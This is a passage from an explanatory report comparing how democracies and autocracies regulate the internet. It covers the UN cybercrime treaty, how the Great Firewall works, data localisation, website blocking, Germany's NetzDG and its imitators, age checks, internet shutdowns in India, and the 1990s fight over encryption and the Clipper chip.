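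The draft treaty changed a great deal during the negotiations. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but got a text on offences such as hacking and fraud. Shortly before the negotiations ended, Iran asked to delete a clause that forbids using the treaty to suppress human rights, and lost the vote 102 to 23. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi the following October. The EU signed it there, but the United States did not.

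Russia thus won the UN forum it wanted, while liberal states kept out most of the political offences it had proposed. But states may also use the treaty to request electronic evidence about any crime that carries at least four years in prison, and each state sets its own sentences. A government that punishes criticism that severely could therefore ask another state for a critic's data, although that state would have grounds to refuse.

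The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect (RTB News, *UN Cybercrime Treaty to be Signed in Hanoi to Tackle Global Offences*, 2025). A Russian official put the number of signatories at 95 in October 2026, according to Russian state media (Sputnik Việt Nam, *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng*, 2026). Ratification has moved more slowly. In late September, Vietnam was still urging governments to speed it up (Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam, *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh*, 2026). Russia, which initiated the convention, planned to ratify it only with reservations.

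The old dispute over who may take part has also reappeared under the new treaty. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on the role of non-governmental groups at the treaty's meetings. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) points out that the proposals include limits on referring to the situation in particular countries, which would make it hard to present evidence of abuse. States will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) describes this as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

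### Twenty years after the World Summit

The UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit ended on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted a joint text without a vote. The review had nearly failed. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, described late objections to several dozen paragraphs, then further objections to a compromise version, which continued until the Assembly's president intervened.

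The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent and urges states to refrain from internet shutdowns. It states that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It also reaffirms the sovereign equality of states, asks the Forum to arrange a dialogue among governments and keeps the phrase "enhanced cooperation" from Tunis. Sovereigntists have long read that phrase as a promise of a new process among governments, while liberals have read it as a call for better cooperation within the existing bodies. The next review is due in 2035.

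Both camps could therefore accept nearly the same compromise in 2025 as in 2005, including an unchanged definition of internet governance. This is weak evidence of convergence, because governments agreed on wording that doesn't settle who has the final say. It doesn't support the divergence hypothesis either, because the rivals had ample opportunity to set up a competing ICANN and did not.

The camps bargained hard over both ICANN and cybercrime, but the results depended heavily on what would happen if the talks failed. That was set by the starting position, which explains more than either hypothesis. ICANN already existed, so a failure to agree left the liberal arrangement in place. Russia needed only a majority to start a worldwide cybercrime treaty, because none existed yet.

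### How the Great Firewall fits a shared network

China's Great Firewall is a set of filters that operate mainly on the links between Chinese networks and the rest of the world. When a reader in Shanghai tries to open a banned foreign newspaper's website, the filters can intervene at three points.

The first is address lookup. The reader's computer requests the number that matches the newspaper's name. A filter recognises the name and sends back a false number, which arrives before the real one. The computer accepts the first answer and tries to connect to the wrong machine.

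Routing controls can block a reader who already has a website's numerical address. Routers, the machines that pass packets from one network to the next, can discard everything sent to an address on a blocklist. This is easy to do, but it can also block thousands of unrelated websites, because a hosting company may put them all at the same address.

The filters can inspect any packets that do get through. Encryption now hides the contents of most web pages, but the message that opens a connection usually still shows the name of the site. When a filter finds a banned name, it sends both computers a forged reset, the standard signal for closing a broken connection, and they disconnect. In 2020 China began to drop connections that used an early technique for hiding the name.

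Countries other than China use these methods too. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) cites research that found false lookups and injected packets aimed at tools for evading censorship in Iran, Oman, Qatar and Kuwait. Internet providers in Spain and India have used similar techniques, some under court orders.

China's firewall can coexist with shared internet protocols because it relies on them. It answers lookups of blocked sites with false addresses in the standard format, and it breaks connections by forging the reset messages that computers ordinarily use to end them. It can also drop packets, since no protocol requires a network to deliver every one. China can block a newspaper without asking ICANN to remove its domain name, and Chinese exporters can still email customers abroad. The state controls websites hosted in China more through law than through border filters, since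 each site needs a government licence.

National blocking sometimes affects users in other countries. In 2008 a Pakistani carrier tried to block YouTube at home by announcing a false route to it. Networks elsewhere accepted the announcement, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world for about two hours. In 2010 some users in Chile received false answers from China because their lookups had reached a copy of a root server in Beijing. Network operators ended both incidents without any intergovernmental process.

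### Why the protocols stayed common

Network effects discourage states from leaving the shared internet. China has about 1.1 billion of the world's roughly 6 billion internet users. If it adopted an incompatible protocol, its users would lose contact with about 82% of all users, while everyone else would lose contact with 18%. The real loss would be smaller, since most Chinese users deal mainly with each other and engineers could build gateways between the systems. But the split would still hurt exporters and researchers, and the Great Firewall already gives the government much of the control it wants with less disruption.

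Two episodes strained the shared system. In 2019, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and its partners proposed to the ITU a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, known as New IP. Western governments and many engineers objected that it would give states more control over networks, and the ITU did not adopt it. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke the .ru domain. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. A 2019 Russian law had required state filtering equipment on the country's networks and a national backup for the name system, but Russia kept using the common root.

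The divergence hypothesis fails for protocols, since even a major war did not lead rivals to adopt separate ones. This supports the convergence hypothesis less than it might seem to, because China adopted the existing protocols when it connected in 1994, well before today's rivalry over technology, so competition can't have caused the original similarity. At most, rivals now have a reason to stay on a network whose customers and information they want. Rivals also had strong reasons to use a common system in mobile telephony, where they came to share standards while they fought over equipment.

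### The spread of data localisation

Rules on where companies keep data have changed much more. Data localisation laws require certain data to be stored or processed inside a country. Some require only a local copy, while others forbid the data to leave. Russia has required companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases in Russia since 2015. China's cybersecurity law of 2017 required operators of critical systems to store data locally. India, a democracy, ordered payment companies in 2018 to keep payment records only in India, and Australia requires its national health records to stay in the country.

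In 2021 Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes data localisation rules, counted 62 countries with such rules, up from 35 in 2017. The number of measures rose from 67 to 144, of which China had 29 and India 12. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, using a narrower definition, counted 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. Part of the difference arises because the think tank also counts rules that make transfers so difficult that firms keep data at home in practice.

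More adoption does not always mean convergence. If we score each of about 195 countries 1 for requiring data localisation and 0 for not requiring it, the standard deviation rises from 0.38 in 2017 to 0.47 in 2021, so countries became more divided over whether to have such rules. This result depends on treating countries without a rule as alike, which is reasonable here because many governments had considered localisation and rejected it. In 2018, for example, the EU banned its members from requiring local storage of non-personal data, except for reasons of public security.

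The United States and China moved closer together on cross-border data transfers. The United States long opposed restrictions on data flows and wrote bans on data localisation into trade agreements. In 2023 it withdrew its support for such a ban at the World Trade Organization. In April 2025 it began to prohibit or restrict transfers of large sets of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. China loosened its rules in March 2024, when it exempted many smaller transfers from official review. Both countries now allow some transfers and restrict others.

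Rivalry clearly drove the American rule, which names the states it is meant to keep out. It explains much less elsewhere, because other governments adopted similar measures for different reasons. The EU's most serious disputes over data transfers have been with its ally, the United States, and concerned American surveillance. India's central bank wanted access to payment records to supervise the companies that handle them.

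The United States and China adopted similar instruments, but with different safeguards. US officials published a draft of their rule and took public comments, and companies can challenge the rule in court. Under China's 2022 rules on security assessments, a company that disagrees with the regulator's decision can ask the same regulator to reconsider, and the second decision is final.

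## Did democracies take up the internet blocking associated with autocracies?

Control tools are instruments that autocracies use widely to block, monitor or shut off communication, or to track people. China's Great Firewall is the best known. Democracies have adopted several of these tools to different degrees. Internet providers in most democracies now block some websites, and many democracies require platforms to remove illegal posts. Age checks have spread quickly since 2023. Network shutdowns remain rare in democracies other than India.

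### Blocking by internet providers

Democracies started by blocking narrow targets. In 2002 a district government in Düsseldorf ordered local internet providers to block two American neo-Nazi sites. Two years later BT, Britain's largest provider, introduced Cleanfeed, which blocks child abuse images using a list kept by a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation. No law required BT to do this. *Internet filtering trends in liberal democracies* (Wright and Breindl, 2013) reports that by 2013 nine democracies, including Sweden, Italy, Canada and the United States, had voluntary or semi-official systems for blocking such images.

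Many of these systems are more open with users than China's. When a connection breaks in Shanghai, the user can't easily tell whether the cause is a block or a fault. Many European filters show a page that explains the block and may include instructions for challenging it. The lists of blocked sites are usually secret, because people who want the images could use a published list to find them. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a list contains anything else.

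Blocking later spread to gambling and piracy, and its scale grew. York (2023), in *Understanding Internet Censorship in Democracies*, puts Sweden's list of child abuse sites at around 1,000. Under Italy's Piracy Shield, which started in February 2024, football leagues and other rights holders enter the addresses of illegal streams into an official system, and providers must block them within 30 minutes. No judge reviews the addresses first. By the regulator's count, the system had disabled more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 IP addresses by January 2026. It had also cut off Google Drive in Italy for several hours. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) examined blocking laws in all 27 EU countries and warned of harmful side effects. It noted that rights holders are quick to call for blocks because they bear none of the costs.

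This blocking had little to do with rivalry between states, but some later blocks did. In June 2020, after a deadly clash on the border with China, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and internet providers had to block their sites. The ban was a sanctions measure that needed no prior court order. RT's French arm challenged it in an EU court and lost. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio 2026), a report for the campaign group Access Now, adds two cases from 2025. Lithuania blocked two Russian social networks under EU sanctions, and TikTok was unavailable in the United States for 14 hours under a law aimed at its Chinese owner. China had blocked the main American platforms years earlier, so in this respect the rivals became more alike.

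### Why France kept its blocking law and Germany dropped its own

France and Germany both considered compulsory blocking of child abuse images in 2009, and Wright and Breindl compared what happened next. In Germany, five large providers signed a blocking agreement with the government on 22 April. Critics, including the Social Democrats in the governing coalition, objected that the agreement had no legal basis. On 18 June, parliament passed the Access Impediment Act, which provided a legal basis for blocking and extended it to all providers. By then a petition against blocking had become the country's most successful online petition, with 134,015 signatures in total.

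Germany never applied the law. After an election that autumn, the liberal Free Democrats, who had promised to end blocking, replaced the Social Democrats in the coalition, and parliament revoked the act in December 2011. Opponents had proposed removing the material instead of blocking it. They showed that most of it sat on servers in countries such as the United States and the Netherlands, where it was illegal and the police could have it removed. Blocking only hid it from people who didn't know how to get around the filter.

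The French government included internet blocking in LOPPSI 2, a broad security law. The law let officials block "obvious" child pornography without a court order, but its harsher penalties for foreign offenders and forced evictions from illegal settlements drew more criticism. In March 2011 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down thirteen of the law's articles but upheld blocking as proportionate.

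Wright and Breindl also coded the arguments in leading newspapers from August 2008 to December 2011. They found 270 relevant articles in five German papers and 76 in three French ones. Critics of blocking made 55% of the statements in Germany (814 of 1,492) and 65% in France (168 of 260). The debate was much smaller in France, and the critics there lost despite making a larger share of the statements. *Discourse networks on state-mandated access blocking in Germany and France* (Breindl, 2013) explains that their opposition stayed largely in online media and did not shift a policy agenda dominated by security. Two countries are too few to isolate a cause, and the German repeal might not have happened without the change of coalition.

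### Twenty-one democracies compared

Busch, Theiner and Breindl (2017), in *Internet censorship in liberal democracies*, examined whether democracies had learned from autocracies. They studied 21 countries and found that most had introduced blocking by 2015. Some relied on internet providers to regulate themselves, as Britain did with Cleanfeed. Others passed laws, and others still, including the Scandinavian countries, used partnerships between the state and companies.

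Summarising research on this question in *Managing Democracy in the Digital Age*, Schwanholz, Graham and Stoll (2018) report that democracies seem to follow autocracies in blocking web pages but regulate the practice differently. Democracies also differ a good deal from one another, even though they face similar pressures. On this account, the instruments converged but the rules for using them did not.

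This similarity is weak evidence that democracies learned from China. Busch and colleagues found that democracies turned to blocking where content rules are hard to enforce, as with child abuse images, piracy and online gambling. They could have reached the same solution without studying China's. Their targets also differed from China's, since Flonk found that democracies mainly control content related to security.

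A democratic government doesn't guarantee better safeguards either. Wright and Breindl were most worried about self-regulation, because a private filter can operate without the parliamentary debate and judicial review that a law has to go through. By that standard, France's blocking law was more accountable than Britain's early filter, even though it was more coercive.

### The NetzDG law and its imitators

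Blocking a whole platform is a crude way to suppress a single post. York describes how companies such as Facebook and YouTube learned to avoid such blocks by removing the post themselves, or by hiding it in one country. Governments increasingly required this by law. An early US law, passed in 1998, lets copyright holders demand removals, but the most influential law on hateful content was German.

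Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017. The arrival of about a million refugees and migrants had set off a wave of online hatred, and the government thought platforms' voluntary promises had failed. The law covered social networks with more than two million users. When a user complained about a post, the network had to remove it within 24 hours if it was manifestly unlawful, and generally within seven days if it was less obviously unlawful. Fines could reach €50 million. The law relied on speech offences already in the criminal code, including insult and defamation, and created no new ones.

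At least 13 countries, as well as the EU, soon adopted or proposed models similar to Germany's (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019, *The Digital Berlin Wall*). The campaign group Freedom House rated five of the 13 countries "not free" online, five "partly free" and three "free". The table compares some of them with Germany.

| Country | Deadline for removal | What triggers the duty | Content covered |
|---|---|---|---|
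| Germany | 24 hours or 7 days | A user's complaint | Listed criminal offences |
| France (bill) | 24 hours | A user's complaint | Obviously hateful content |
| Kenya | 24 hours | A user's complaint | "Undesirable" political content |
| Singapore | Not specified | A minister's order | False statements of fact |
| Venezuela | 6 hours | Publication of the post | Hatred and discrimination |
| Vietnam | 24 hours | A minister's order | Many categories, including insults to leaders and the flag |

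The countries that imitated Germany's law copied its short deadlines, its fines and the idea of making platforms responsible for their users' posts, but many left out the law's limits. Several replaced defined offences with vague categories such as fake news, and in Singapore and Vietnam a minister could order a removal. Russia and Vietnam gave such powers to authorities whose decisions were not open to independent review. Critics said the German law left judgments about speech to companies with little due process, but Germany had independent courts.

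Politicians also misdescribed the original law, Germany's NetzDG. Malaysia's communications minister defended his country's 2018 law by calling NetzDG an "anti-fake news law", although NetzDG does not make spreading false news an offence. Within weeks, a Malaysian court convicted a man for a video that claimed the police had taken 50 minutes to reach a shooting, while the police said they had taken eight.

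Germany's example probably did more to justify these laws than to cause them. Nine of the 13 countries cited NetzDG in their laws, bills or debates, and a Russian bill that did so appeared less than two weeks after the German law passed. The other four, Kenya, Vietnam, India and Australia, did not cite it, and Mchangama and Fiss concede that several governments might have tightened their rules anyway. A follow-up by Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020), in *The Digital Berlin Wall*, raised the count to at least 25 countries but found no direct link to NetzDG for five of the eleven latest additions. Turkey's 2020 law refers directly to the German one, but York notes that it also lets courts slow internet access.

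The law's effect inside Germany is also uncertain. In the first half of 2020, YouTube removed 23% of the 388,824 items that users reported under NetzDG, and Twitter removed 16% of 765,715. The justice minister saw no evidence that platforms were deleting lawful posts. Mchangama and Alkiviadou reply that these figures exclude what platforms delete under their own rules. Facebook removed 2,308 items under NetzDG in those six months, but more than 20 million under its own hate speech ban in the second quarter alone. They suspect that laws like NetzDG pushed Facebook to be stricter, but Facebook's automated detection was also improving quickly.

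Courts and legislatures later undid some of these laws. France's Constitutional Council struck down the main parts of the French version in 2020, and Malaysia repealed its law. In Germany, the EU's Digital Services Act has largely replaced NetzDG since 2024. The Act sets no general 24-hour deadline for removing content, and it requires platforms to tell users why they removed something and to let them appeal.

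Elsewhere, deadlines have shortened. Since May 2026, American platforms have had 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. India cut its deadline for complying with official orders from 36 hours to three in February 2026. That October, SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) described a crackdown on social media posts during protests against India's chief election commissioner.

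### Age checks

Mchangama and Fiss included the British plan for what became the Online Safety Act in their count of 13 models. York criticised a later draft for covering speech that was legal but harmful. Before passing the act in 2023, Parliament dropped the duty covering such speech for adults but kept it for children.

Since July 2025, services that allow pornography, or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, have had to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children from seeing it. These include estimating a user's age from a photograph, or checking an identity document or bank record. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a service still refuses to comply, the regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to order internet providers to block it.

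Germany had limited online pornography to verified adults since 2003, but had trouble enforcing this against foreign sites. The recent wave of age-verification laws began with Louisiana's, which took effect in January 2023. By the start of 2026, about half of US states had similar laws, and the Supreme Court had upheld Texas's. A 2024 French law lets the media regulator order blocks on pornographic sites that fail to check ages, without going to court first. Australia went further in December 2025 by barring children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Within weeks, the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

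China also limits what children do online. Since 2021 it has let minors play online games for only one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and companies check players' names against a state identity system. Australia uses similar tools, but its law bars platforms from insisting on government identification and requires them to destroy data collected for the age check. Without such limits, an age check can become an identity check. South Korea, a democracy, made large websites verify the identity of people who posted comments from 2007. Its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012 for restricting free speech.

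### Network shutdowns

India has shut down the internet far more often than any other democracy. Jadhav (2026), in *#DataViz*, used SFLC.in's records to count 935 shutdowns between 2012 and 9 November 2026, nearly half of them in Jammu and Kashmir. The longest restriction there lasted 552 days. Officials imposed 70% of all the shutdowns in anticipation of trouble.

The number of shutdowns in India rose from three in 2012 to 136 in 2018 and has since fallen. The 33 recorded so far in 2026 are the fewest in a decade. Access Now's count, which uses different methods, also shows a decline. Of the 313 shutdowns Rosson and Anthonio recorded worldwide in 2025, 65 were in India, its fewest since 2017. Only Myanmar had more, with 95. India's share of shutdowns worldwide fell from 63% in 2020 to 21% in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026), partly because other governments were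 cutting access more often.

Protests also account for a larger share of India's shutdowns, up from 8% in 2021 to 47% in 2025. Delhi has had 11 shutdowns since 2012, seven of them in 2026. One of these, during a student protest in July, became the capital's longest after the government extended it twice in a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (2026).

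Indian law has safeguards on shutdowns, but the government may not always follow them. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that governments must publish shutdown orders so that people can challenge them, and that shutdowns must be temporary and proportionate. Hindustan Times' *‘Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar’* (2026) reported a complaint by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, that the government had published no order when the July shutdowns began.

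India's status as a democracy is also disputed. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, has rated it a flawed democracy, while the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classes it as an electoral autocracy. Human Rights Watch's *So What’s This Democracy We’re Talking About?* (2026) accuses the government of weakening the Election Commission and interfering with the courts. If V-Dem is right, many of India's shutdowns are evidence of how a country behaves as its democracy declines, and weaker evidence of what stable democracies will do.

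Other democracies have used shutdowns only occasionally. In 2011 San Francisco's transit agency cut mobile service in some stations to hinder a protest. California then passed a law that generally requires a court order for such shutdowns. Panama cut internet and mobile service in one province for nearly two weeks in 2025, during protests over pensions. France blocked TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia during riots in May 2024. The country's highest administrative court ruled the block unlawful long after it had ended.

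### The pandemic as a test

The Covid-19 pandemic gave every government a reason to control information at the same time. In *Internet Control and Disinformation Across Regime Types*, Kneuer, Schünemann and Bahms (2024) used the pandemic to test whether democracies and autocracies were converging. They sorted countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and autocracies, and tracked each group's average scores from 2006 to 2023. Most of the scores came from V-Dem, which asks experts to rate each country.

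| Measure | Full democracies | Flawed democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal regulation of online content | Rose in the pandemic, then returned to its earlier level | At its earlier level afterwards | Rose after the pandemic |
| Efforts to censor the internet | Rose sharply in 2020 | Rose sharply in 2020 | Rose later |
| Censorship of social media in practice | Rose slightly afterwards | Rose slightly afterwards | Rose steadily from 2020 |
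| Social media shutdowns | Rose, then fell back in 2023 | Rose after 2021 | Rose in the pandemic |

Democratic governments also sent Twitter many more removal requests. The increase began in 2018 and sped up during the pandemic. Kneuer and colleagues conclude that democracies are becoming more like autocracies in their practices. They found it most striking that the spread of false information by governments increased after the pandemic only in full democracies.

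On blocking and censorship, their results show that all the groups became more restrictive on some measures, but not that the gap between them narrowed. After the pandemic, full democracies reversed their increase in content regulation while autocracies increased theirs further, so the two groups diverged. Autocracies also remained far more willing to shut down social media. Removal requests are a poor measure of the gap, because a government that blocks Twitter has little need to send any. The study compares averages and simple correlations, so it can't show whether any government copied another.

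### Does lawful blocking stay within its limits?

Supporters of blocking argue that it differs in kind from censorship when it targets illegal material under a public law. *A Decade After SOPA/PIPA, It's Time to Revisit Website Blocking* (2022), from the think tank ITIF, makes this case for blocking piracy sites, arguing that some content has no more right to exist online than offline and that blocking has not broken the internet as opponents predicted. *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe* (2020) lends some support by describing many new internet rules as extensions of each democracy's existing practices. On this view, Germany restricts hate speech online because it already did so in print, and China's example had no influence.

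Critics reply that building a filter for one purpose encourages its use for others. Breindl, in *Internet Blocking in Liberal Democracies*, lists this "mission creep" among the political problems with blocking, along with the bad example it sets for authoritarian states. York argues that democracies censor too, and differ from autocracies only in what they censor. She adds that the usual democratic protections are lost when democracies rely on companies to censor.

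Blocking has expanded, as predicted. In 2011 film studios persuaded the English High Court to order BT to use its Cleanfeed filter against a piracy site. Their case was stronger because BT already had the filter. France extended blocking from child abuse images to terrorist content in 2014, and to pornographic sites without age checks in 2024. Even in Germany, providers and rights holders set up a private scheme in 2021 to block piracy sites.

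Safeguards sometimes held or grew stronger as blocking expanded. The English studios had to convince a judge in open court, which no one had to do when BT first built Cleanfeed, and the German scheme switched to court orders in 2025. France needed a new law for each expansion, and an independent official can challenge the blocks on terrorist content. These limits have mostly kept blocking out of domestic politics, but a judge's approval doesn't guarantee that. In 2017 Spanish courts ordered providers to block dozens of websites about a Catalan independence referendum that the Constitutional Court had suspended. The orders followed Spanish law, and the sites concerned one of the country's most divisive political questions.

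## Why did encryption controls fall in the 1990s, and why are they returning?

Encryption limits what the authorities can read. In the 1990s most democracies stopped trying to restrict strong encryption, while China and Russia kept their controls. Since 2013 several democracies have again demanded access to encrypted messages and files.

### Keys, escrow and export limits

The key that scrambles a message is a long number, and in the simplest systems the same key unscrambles it. An eavesdropper who can't find a flaw in the method has to try every possible key. Each binary digit, or bit, added to the key doubles the number of possibilities. The table shows how long the search would take a machine that tests a billion keys a second.

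| Key length | Time to try every key | Where this length mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes | Usual limit on US exports until the end of 1996 |
| 56 bits | 2.3 years | General limit in the 1998 Wassenaar export rules |
| 64 bits | 585 years | Limit for mass-market software in the same rules |
| 80 bits | 38 million years | The US government's Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | About 10²² years | Free for anyone to use in France from March 1999 |

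Specialised machines were already faster than that. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a computer that cost less than $250,000.

Two strangers can agree on a secret key even while someone listens. In a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, both sides start from two public numbers, say 2 and 11. Alice picks a secret 3, works out 2³ = 8 and sends 8 to Bob. Bob picks a secret 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. Alice raises 5 to the power of 3 and gets 125, which leaves 4 after division by 11. Bob raises 8 to the power of 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. Both now hold the key 4, which neither sent. An eavesdropper could easily work out the secret numbers when the numbers are this small, but not when they are hundreds of digits long.

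In end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end of a conversation hold the key, so the company carrying the messages can't read them or give the police a readable copy. One way around this is key escrow, in which someone deposits a copy of the key where the authorities can obtain it. Governments can also use export controls, which require firms to get a licence before selling encryption abroad. American law classed encryption as a munition. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but the government generally refused export licences for products it couldn't break.

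### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary phone calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recounts that officials feared criminals would use it to escape wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, hurriedly designed an alternative that let investigators decrypt calls. AT&T agreed to use it, and the government promised to buy many of the new devices. The Clinton administration announced the design, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Manufacturers that adopted it could export strong encryption freely.

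Before two Clipper devices exchanged any data, the sending chip transmitted a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The first 32 bits identified the chip. Another 80 held the key for that conversation, encrypted with a key unique to the chip. The last 16 were a checksum, which the receiving chip used to test whether the field was valid. The sending chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all Clipper devices before sending it.

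To decrypt a conversation, investigators recorded the field along with the encrypted traffic. They decrypted the field with the family key, read the chip's serial number and sent it to two government agencies, each of which held one share of that chip's unique key. Investigators combined the shares bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed, so shares beginning 1011 and 0110 gave a key beginning 1101. They used that key to decrypt the conversation key, and then used the conversation key to decrypt the conversation. Splitting the key was a safeguard because one share alone reveals nothing about it.

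Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what stopped people from using the chip's strong cipher without giving up the key. The NSA had given him samples of a card with a closely related chip and had agreed that he could publish the results. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field. But because it didn't have the sender's unique key, it could test only the field's checksum, not whether the field contained the real conversation key.

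A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 passes. A user could program a computer to feed random fields to the chip until it accepted one, and then send that field instead of the real one. The other device would work normally, and investigators who opened the field would find a useless key.

In June 1994, the US standards agency replied that the design had met its basic objective, secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps, and stressed that its use was voluntary (NIST, 1994). A criminal could indeed avoid escrow more easily by buying another product, but that was also the plan's main weakness, since it would catch only people who made no effort to avoid it. AT&T remained the only company to produce a full product with the chip.

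### The economic case against export limits

The government kept pursuing escrow after it gave up on Clipper. From January 1997 it let firms export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a form of escrow in which private companies could hold the keys. Export licences thus became the government's main way to press firms to adopt escrow, and industry attacked the policy on economic grounds.

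Suppose 100 foreign customers want strong encryption and would all buy it from American firms. If foreign suppliers could serve only 10 of them, an export ban would make American firms lose 100 sales and would keep strong encryption from 90 customers. If foreign suppliers could serve 95, American firms would still lose 100 sales, but the ban would keep strong encryption from only five customers.

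Foreign supply of encryption products grew during the decade. In 1991 CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War body for coordinating export controls, decided to allow exports of mass-market encryption software, but the United States kept separate rules, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*. The Swiss government told EPIC, an American privacy group that campaigned against controls, that it would keep its efficient permit process to help Swiss exporters win market share. Some American firms moved their encryption work to Switzerland and similar countries. Researchers had trouble finding this kind of race towards lax rules in environmental policy, though in encryption the laxer rules gave users more protection.

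The export limits also weakened products inside the United States. A software firm could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, or save money by selling the weak one everywhere. Firms make the same calculation in the Brussels effect, but here a rule about foreign sales changed what people could buy at home. This had some value for the NSA. A determined buyer might still find strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their software, so their traffic stayed readable.

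### The Bernstein lawsuit

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without an export licence. He argued that source code, the text of a program as a person writes it, is speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 and held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained scientific expression. EPIC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) quotes the court's finding that the rules "vest boundless discretion in government officials".

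The ruling never became a lasting precedent. The court withdrew it that September to rehear the case before more judges, and the government rewrote the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the suit in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

### The OECD guidelines and the Wassenaar changes

The United States wanted its allies to adopt escrow too, and lobbied for it at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. France and Britain supported it, but Japan, Canada, Germany and the Scandinavian countries did not. The guidelines that the OECD adopted on 27 March 1997 contain eight principles, including users' right to choose their encryption. Seven set out what should happen, while the principle on lawful access provides only that national policies "may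 allow" it. The guidelines aren't binding, but EPIC reports that Canada, Germany, Ireland and Finland based liberal national policies on them.

The next attempt came in the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, through which 33 states then coordinated export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. On 3 December 1998 its members lifted export controls on encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The United States and Britain asked for special treatment for escrow products, but the other members refused. This outcome fits Drezner's theory well, because the United States could not make a global rule that the main European governments opposed.

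Wassenaar liberalised encryption controls less than it appears to have. Its rules had previously exempted mass-market software of any strength, so the 64-bit limit tightened them on paper. However, the limit didn't cover internet downloads, Canada and Germany announced that they planned no strict new restrictions, and members dropped the limit two years later. The general limit was 56 bits, a key length that the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had already cracked.

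France changed course more sharply than any other democracy. It had adopted key escrow by law in 1996, but in January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that France would scrap the system. In March the government freed the use of keys of up to 128 bits, and in 2004 it lifted the remaining limits on use. The United States stopped requiring key recovery plans on 31 December 1998, when it also freed exports of 56-bit products to all but seven countries. In January 2000 it let companies export most encryption products of any strength.

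### How many states moved?

EPIC and the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, an alliance of civil liberties groups that included EPIC, surveyed governments each year. They wrote to about 230 countries and territories to ask about controls on the use, import and export of encryption. The replies were patchy. The surveys listed these states as having strict controls on domestic use.

| Survey | States named | Number |
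|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Belarus, China, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, Singapore | 6 |
| 1999 | The same six, Kazakhstan, Tunisia, Venezuela, Vietnam | 10 |
| 2000 | Belarus, Burma, China, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tunisia, Vietnam | 8 |

The rise from six to ten doesn't show that controls were spreading. The 1998 survey had no report on Venezuela or Vietnam, and the 1999 survey had none on Burma. Of the original six countries, only Israel and Singapore left the list.

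Very few democracies had restricted encryption at home to begin with. *Cryptography and Liberty 2000* (Madsen and Banisar, 2000) names only two countries that explicitly reversed such controls, France and Belgium, and Belgium had hardly used its own. *Cryptography and Liberty* (Global Internet Liberty Campaign) describes a 1994 Belgian law that let the phone company disconnect anyone who used encryption without key escrow, but the government never issued the regulations needed to apply it. Taiwan and others dropped their escrow plans before carrying them out.

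Liberalisation in the democracies therefore mostly changed export rules and also plans. *Cryptography and Liberty 1998* (Madsen, 1998) found American policy the most surprising of all, because almost every other industrial democracy had few controls or none. The United States and France moved towards the position most democracies already held, while the gap between democracies and the strictest autocracies stayed wide.

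### What China and Russia kept

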